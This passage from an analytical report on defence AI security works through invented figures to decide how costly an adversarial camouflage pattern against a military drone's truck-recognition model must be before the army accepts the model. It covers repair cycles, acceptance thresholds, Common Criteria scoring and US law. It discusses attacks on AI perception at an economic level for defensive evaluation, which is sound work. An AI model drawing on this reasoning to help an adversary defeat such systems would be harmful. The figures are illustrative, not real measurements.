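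The army has 60 times the group's budget, so it can easily bear a ratio of 3. The group may not even manage five rounds, because the $100,000 figure applies only if the group has a stand-in model and people who can use it. The state would have to supply both, and a finished pattern doesn't include either.

The army cannot outspend the state because its budget is only 0.6 times as large, so to outlast it the army would need a cost-exchange ratio below 0.6. At the state's present cost of adapting, the army would have to complete each repair for less than $60,000, which is less than half of what it pays for retesting alone. Alternatively, it could raise the state's cost of adapting above $500,000. If both sides continued at present costs until the army's money ran out, the army would have spent $30 million and the state $10 million.

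### The speed of repair

In practice, both sides would run out of time long before 100 rounds. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and colleagues compare attacks on models with the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War. Success in that contest depended on how quickly each side noticed that the enemy had defeated its equipment, withdrew it and issued a replacement.

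For AI, they estimate that developing a repair takes days to weeks, installing new software takes hours, and training people in new procedures takes weeks. Detection time varies widely because it depends on luck and on how often somebody checks the model's results. They think protecting a model against a specific attack is often trivial once the defender has found it, and in their radar test, retraining restored almost all the lost performance. But they didn't study what happens when the attacker adapts repeatedly, so their results don't show whether later repairs would be as easy as the first.

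Suppose the adversary sends two trucks a day. With an exposure probability of 2%, the army discovers a pattern after 25 days on average. If the repair takes another 30 days, the pattern works for 55 days. The adversary then needs 60 days to develop the next one and uses ordinary nets in the meantime. Each round lasts 115 days, so about three rounds fit in a year, and they cost the army less than $1 million.

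The army's main loss is therefore the trucks that get through, which the ratio leaves out. The pattern hides 50% of the trucks and an ordinary net hides 30%, so the number that get through each year depends on how much of the year the adversary has a working pattern.

| Invented case | Share of time with a working pattern | Trucks through per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nets only | 0% | 219 |
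| Repair in 3 days | 32% | 265 |
| Repair in 30 days | 48% | 289 |
| Adversary always has the next pattern ready | 100% | 365 |

The army benefits from a repair only until the next pattern appears. If the state develops several patterns in advance and switches whenever the army repairs the model, each repair stops only a pattern the state has already given up, and as many trucks get through as if the army had done nothing. This works only if the patterns are different enough that one repair doesn't defeat them all.

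### When adapting is cheap

Cheap adaptation can also change the result of the payoff test. One pattern earns the adversary $38,000 more per use than an ordinary net, or $1.9 million in total. This is slightly less than the $2 million it costs to develop, so an adversary that expected to use only one pattern would not attack the model.

But the adversary doesn't have to spend most of that $2 million again. After the repair, it can spend $100,000 on adapting and gain another $1.9 million, a profit of $1.8 million. Over the two rounds it comes out $1.7 million ahead, so the model fails the test that it narrowly passed when the army considered only one round.

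Let *G* be the gain from one pattern before the army repairs the model, *D* the cost of developing the first pattern, *D*₂ the cost of each later one, and *m* the number of later rounds. Attacking is worthwhile if

*D* < *G* + *m*(*G* − *D*₂).

With *m* = 0, this is the earlier test, and with *m* = 1, the right side is $3.7 million. The adversary doesn't have to be confident of a second round. If it pays $100,000 to try and gains $1.9 million when it succeeds, an 11% chance of success is enough to make up for the loss on the first pattern.

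These figures assume that the army repairs the model as soon as it discovers a pattern. If the repair takes 30 days, the adversary gets 60 more uses and gains about $4.2 million from the first pattern alone.

The army could shorten each round by having analysts check more of the pictures the model leaves unmarked. This table shows how many patterns the adversary would need to recover its costs, again assuming instant repairs.

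| Exposure probability | Average uses per pattern | Gain from each later pattern after adapting | Patterns needed to recover costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | $1,800,000 | 2 |
| 4% | 25 | $850,000 | 3 |
| 10% | 10 | $280,000 | 7 |
| 20% | 5 | $90,000 | 22 |

Doubling the exposure probability deterred the adversary when it had only one pattern, but now it only makes the adversary wait until it has a third. To make adapting unprofitable altogether, the army would have to raise the exposure probability above 38%. If analysts recognise the pattern in 40% of the pictures they check, they would have to check 95% of the pictures the model leaves unmarked, and the army would have little reason to own the model. An exposure probability of 20% might be enough in practice, since few adversaries would plan on 22 successful patterns.

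The army could also try to raise the cost of adapting. Its supplier might change the model's design and training data at each repair to make the adversary's stand-in less useful. In RAND's experiment with small pictures, attacks developed on a badly matched stand-in still worked, so this may not help much. It might help more to make it harder for the adversary to test patterns under live drones, for example by flying unpredictable routes.

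Applying Nitze's criterion posed a similar problem, because it required predicting the other side's next move. In *Memorandum From the Undersecretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)*, Ikle complained that SDI's defences had to be guaranteed in advance to be cost-effective against countermeasures "we have only imagined". The army can test countermeasures rather than imagine them, by having the red team attack the model again after each retraining and recording what each new pattern costs. If the second pattern costs $100,000, the third $300,000 and the fourth $900,000, the repairs are making the model harder to break. If the cost stays at $100,000, the army should expect to keep paying for repairs for as long as it uses the model.

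## Setting the acceptance threshold

By this point the army has an attack cost, a payoff and a budget for each adversary. It still has to decide how high the attack cost must be before it accepts the model. It should decide this before the final tests, so that nobody can lower the requirement to suit a disappointing result.

### The procedure

The army first lists the adversaries in scope, which are the armed group and the state. It then asks whether the state would give the group a finished pattern. If so, the army has to assess the two together. It should also write down whom it has left out, such as a disloyal employee of the supplier.

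Next it chooses the test with the lower limit for each adversary. This is the budget test for the group, at $500,000, and the payoff test for the state, at $1.9 million. Let *W* be the lower limit for a given adversary.

The third step is to set the required attack cost. The development cost has to exceed *W* on the last day of the approval as well as the first. If costs halve every *h* months and the approval lasts *t* months, the development cost today must satisfy

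*D*₀ > *M* × *W* × 2^(*t*/*h*),

where *M* is a margin for error and *M* = 1 means no margin. The army already knows of one error to allow for. A state with its own data, stand-in model and access would pay $1.3 million for work that cost the red team $2 million. If that proportion holds for other patterns, *M* should be at least 1.54. The army should make each allowance only once, because a margin on top of figures it has already corrected would lead it to reject sound models.

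The fourth step is an expiry date, which comes from solving the same formula for time:

*t* = *h* × log₂(*D*₀ / (*M* × *W*)).

The approval ends on the earliest date for any adversary in scope, unless a new test supports renewing it.

Some events should force a retest before that date:

- The enemy captures a drone, or a copy of the model leaks.
- Researchers publish a cheaper way to search for patterns, or release a model that makes a better stand-in.
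- The supplier retrains the model or changes the camera.
- The army starts flying at a different height or over different country.
- The army defeats ordinary nets, which makes the printed pattern more valuable.
- Analysts find a disguised truck in a picture the model left unmarked.

Last, a named person accepts the remaining risk in writing. That person should be the commander whose missions depend on the model, since the supplier and the purchasing office have reasons to want it approved. The record should list the cheapest known attack, the tests that found nothing, the adversaries considered out of scope and the assumptions behind the expiry date.

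### What American rules require

US law requires parts of this procedure but does not specify how much an attack must cost. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law (the National Defense Authorization Act), orders the Secretary of Defense to create a security framework for the AI systems that the Department of Defense acquires. Security must be proportional to the risks that theft of the technology or tampering with it would create. The framework must prioritize the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence and weapons systems.

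Section 1513 therefore bases protection mainly on consequences. It comes closest to using attacker capability where it directs the Secretary to design requirements around the attackers most interested in those advanced systems, but it doesn't specify what such attackers can do or spend. Its cost-benefit test weighs the benefits of security against costs on the buyer's side, including slower AI development, and leaves out the attacker's costs.

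The framework has to cover poisoned data, insiders, theft and "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems". It is unclear whether the army's main worry, netting on a truck, would count as tampering, because it changes neither the model nor its data.

A neighbouring provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days and a report on threats by August 31, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the policy must address counterfeit parts, data poisoning, unauthorised access and jailbreaks (inputs that bypass a model's restrictions).

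The department's own testing policy includes *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which gives procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, meaning tests under realistic conditions of use. For developmental testing, done while a system is still being built, the department published a *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and then a *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The second guidebook includes adversarial and continuous testing among its methods and lists quantified risks among the things that data analysis should support. A dated estimate of attack cost would be one way to quantify such a risk.

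The House Armed Services Committee's proposed text of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* covers retesting in more detail. The department would have to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and could respond by retesting a system or limiting its use. In the most serious cases, it would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before use of the system continued. Another section covers AI systems that influence the use of force. It would classify these systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequence, match testing to mission risk, and require periodic re-evaluation. A section on general-purpose AI platforms would require adversarial testing but aims to put new models into service within 30 days of their public release. Neither of these last two sections specifies a level of attacker or a cost of attack.

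That text dates from May 2026. The House passed its bill, including the incident programme, on July 22, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate committee's version would standardise how the military services manage cyber risk. In late November, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the two committees' leaders were still negotiating a final version.

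### Rating an attack in points instead of dollars

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, sets the level of protection according to the attacker's capability. In its evaluation method, Common Criteria (2022), the evaluator rates the "attack potential" of each attack by adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment it requires. A higher total means a harder attack.

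On the general scale for four of the factors, an attack can score up to 19 points for time, 8 for expertise, 11 for knowledge and 10 for opportunity, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips and devices. The total places the attack in one of five categories. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish defence procurement agency FMV, lists these as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

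Each level of evaluation has a pass mark. At one of the lower levels, a product fails if an attacker with less than Enhanced-Basic potential can exploit a vulnerability in it. If the evaluator happens to find a harder attack, the product still passes, but the evaluator has to report the attack as a residual vulnerability, with the time, expertise and other resources it needs. The army could use the same format to record the risk it accepts. These reports don't cover every harder attack, however. Evaluators typically don't recognise vulnerabilities that require very high attack potential, so FMV asks them to report only vulnerabilities one category above the pass mark.

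The red team's netting pattern took a year, so it would get all 19 points for time. A pattern that took seven months would also get 19, because the top score starts at six months. The long projects that matter most against a state therefore all get the same score for time. The five specialists would probably earn most or all of the points for expertise. The pattern would also earn points for knowledge because it required details of the model, and for opportunity because it required trials under live drones. It would lose many of these points if an employee leaked a copy of the model.

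With points, nobody needs to know the price of an informant. But adding them up treats the factors as interchangeable, so a long wait can make up for a lack of expertise in the total. The armed group has one specialist and needs five, and extra months may not solve that. The total also leaves out what the attack is worth to the adversary, so it can replace the budget test but not the payoff test. The army would still need to estimate the payoff for the state, which could probably mount an attack in any category.

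The version for smartcards comes closer to the army's calculation because it scores finding an attack separately from using it. An attack can score at most 6 points for the time needed to find it and 10 for the time needed to use it, so the scale gives more weight to work that an attacker must repeat. Hanging a finished net takes less than a day, which would score the minimum of 3 points for time. If the state gave the pattern to the armed group, only the score for using it would count, and the attack would be much easier for the group.

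Evaluators have also adapted the scale to other products. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, treats the samples an attacker can obtain separately. A version for vehicle recognition seems feasible, but someone would first have to decide how many points to assign to a hundred test flights. The scores would also need regular revision because, according to the Common Criteria method, information and attack tools on the internet can substantially raise a given attacker's potential.

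### The army's verdict

The army wants to use its model for 24 months. At first it assumes that each repair forces the adversary to develop the next pattern from scratch. Over 24 months the development cost halves three times, so today's cost must be eight times each adversary's limit. These figures are invented and include no margin.

| | Armed group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Binding test | Budget | Payoff |
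| Limit today | $500,000 | $1.9 million |
| Required development cost for 24 months | $4 million | $15.2 million |
| Cheapest known pattern | $2 million | $2 million |
| Approval would expire after | 16 months | 18 days |

The model therefore misses the 24-month requirement against both adversaries. For a well-equipped state, the margin of 1.54 raises the required cost to about $23.4 million in the red team's prices, and the model fails on the first day.

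Even a model with no known weakness would be hard to approve for a two-year period. At $15.2 million each, the 29 failed attempts needed for 95% confidence would cost $441 million. Testing only against the group would cost $116 million, because each team would need $4 million today to match what the group could do with $500,000 in two years. Splitting the period into two 12-month approvals would lower that total to about $82 million, because the teams would have to allow for less future progress.

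The army could instead make the pattern less valuable by finding it sooner. After 24 months, the pattern will cost $250,000 to develop. Each use gains the adversary $38,000 more than an ordinary net, so the exposure probability has to reach

$38,000 / $250,000 = 15.2%.

To recognise the pattern and have the model repaired 40% of the time, analysts would have to check 38% of the pictures the model leaves unmarked, compared with 5% now. The model would then protect the army for 24 months against the state, and against the group if the group wants to move trucks. If the group wants a propaganda video, it would not mind being found out, so the protection against it would still last only 16 months.

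In practice, the adversary can adapt its old pattern for $100,000, so the exposure probability must exceed 38% even today. If that cost also halves every eight months, it will fall below $38,000 after about 11 months. From then on, adapting would pay even if the army discovered every pattern on its first use.

The army should therefore apply the threshold to the cost of the next pattern as well as the first. At the original 2% exposure probability, a later pattern would also have to cost $15.2 million today to be unprofitable for the full 24 months, but it costs only $100,000. The cost of the first pattern could still deter the adversary, but only if it exceeded the adversary's expected gain from all the later ones.

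### Which figures change the verdict

The $15.2 million figure depends on guesses, some of which affect it much more than others. Each row of this table changes one invented input and keeps the rest the same, again assuming that the adversary has to start from scratch after each repair.

| Input | Original | Easier for the army | Required cost | Harder for the army | Required cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
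| Halving time | 8 months | 16 months | $5.4 million | 4 months | $121.6 million |
| Length of approval | 24 months | 12 months | $5.4 million | 36 months | $43 million |
| Exposure probability | 2% | 4% | $7.6 million | 1% | $30.4 million |
| Pattern's success rate | 50% | 40% | $7.2 million | 60% | $23.2 million |
| Ordinary net's success rate | 30% | 35% | $11.2 million | 25% | $19.2 million |

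The halving time is the input with the largest effect and the least evidence. The result also depends on which costs fall. If intelligence, data, access and trials, which make up half of the development cost, don't get cheaper, the required cost drops to $3.4 million. Preventing the adversary from getting a copy of the model could therefore be worth more than many rounds of retraining.

A higher truck value can lower the required cost. If a saved truck and its load were worth $400,000 instead of $200,000, the required cost would fall to $2 million. Shooting down the drone would then bring the adversary a net gain of $190,000 per use, almost as much as the pattern's $195,000, so the adversary would have little reason to develop a pattern. A lower requirement for the model does not always mean the army is better off, because in this case it would lose more drones and more trucks would get through.

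Changing only the halving time and the exposure probability together gives required costs from $2.7 million to $243 million. Reporting $15.2 million alone would be misleading, because a reader might think that a model costing $16 million to break was safe. A $2 million pattern falls short of the 24-month requirement everywhere in the range, so the army can be fairly confident in rejecting a two-year approval. Whether the model passes today is much less certain, because an exposure probability between 1% and 4% puts the state's limit today between $950,000 and $3.8 million, with $2 million in the middle of that range.

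### If the model misses the threshold

The army could still approve the model for 12 months of operations against the armed group only. By the end of that period, the pattern would cost about $707,000 to develop, still 1.4 times the group's budget. This approval is safe only while the army has good reason to think that the state isn't supplying the group. The House committee's text allows this kind of conditional or temporary use, but would require measures to reduce the risk.

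Another limit is to fly only at heights where printed patterns fail in the army's own tests. Similarly, an evaluator using the Common Criteria method may set aside a vulnerability if the conditions of use prevent anyone from exploiting it. The army would also have to check how many undisguised trucks the model misses from higher up.

**Independent sensors.** Suppose the army adds a radar that finds half of the trucks the model misses, regardless of what covers them. The printed pattern's success rate drops from 50% to 25% and the ordinary net's from 30% to 15%. The pattern's net gain falls to $45,000 per use, the same as jamming the radio link, so it is no longer worth developing. But an adversary that used to rely on nets would now switch to jamming, which gets 60% of its trucks through, so the army has to protect the radio link at the same time. If it does, shooting down the drone becomes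 the next best method, and the pattern's advantage is $15,000 per use, or $750,000 in total. A $2 million pattern would then be unprofitable for about 11 months instead of 18 days, provided the adversary has to start from scratch after each repair. A net that both blocks radar and fools the camera would remove much of this benefit.

Analysts can get more from the same effort by choosing which pictures to check. If all the adversary's trucks use roads that appear in a tenth of the unmarked pictures, checking 38% of that tenth, or 3.8% of all unmarked pictures, gives the required 15.2% exposure probability. Checking the whole tenth would raise the exposure probability to 40%, which would make even a $100,000 adaptation unprofitable today, though falling costs would make it profitable after about 18 days. The adversary could respond by driving off the roads.

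**Faster repair.** The $15.2 million figure assumes that the army repairs the model on the day it discovers a pattern. If the adversary sends two trucks a day, the required cost is $33.4 million when repair takes 30 days and $17 million when it takes three. Faster repair alone cannot bring the requirement below $15.2 million.

If none of this is enough, the army can reject the model, but it then has to compare the model's risks with those of the alternative. If analysts had to look at every picture themselves, they might get tired and miss more trucks than an adversary could hide with netting. If the alternative is no reconnaissance, every truck goes undetected. A model that fails the threshold may still be better than these options, but the commander who signs for it should know that it failed.

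### When cost should not decide

Cost comparisons suit the drone model because a single failure hides only one truck, and the army can then repair the model. They are the wrong test for a model whose first failure could be catastrophic, such as one that identifies incoming nuclear missiles from radar signals, because repairs would come too late and a good cost-exchange ratio over later rounds would not make up for the damage.

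The evidence is also too weak for such a model. After an expensive series of 29 failed red teams, the army could be 95% confident only that a competent team would succeed less than one time in ten. To bring that limit below one in a thousand with the same confidence, it would need about 3,000 independent failures. Even then, an adversary might misjudge the costs and attack anyway.

The army should therefore rank its models by the worst result of a single failure before it estimates attack costs, much as the House committee's text would sort systems by operational consequence. It should design the whole system around each of the highest-ranked models so that a wrong output cannot cause the disaster by itself. A missile warning, for instance, could require agreement between sensors that work in different ways and a decision by people who can see the original data. The army should still measure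 the cost of fooling each model, because a cheap attack would be a reason to improve it, but a high cost should not be enough to justify relying on it.
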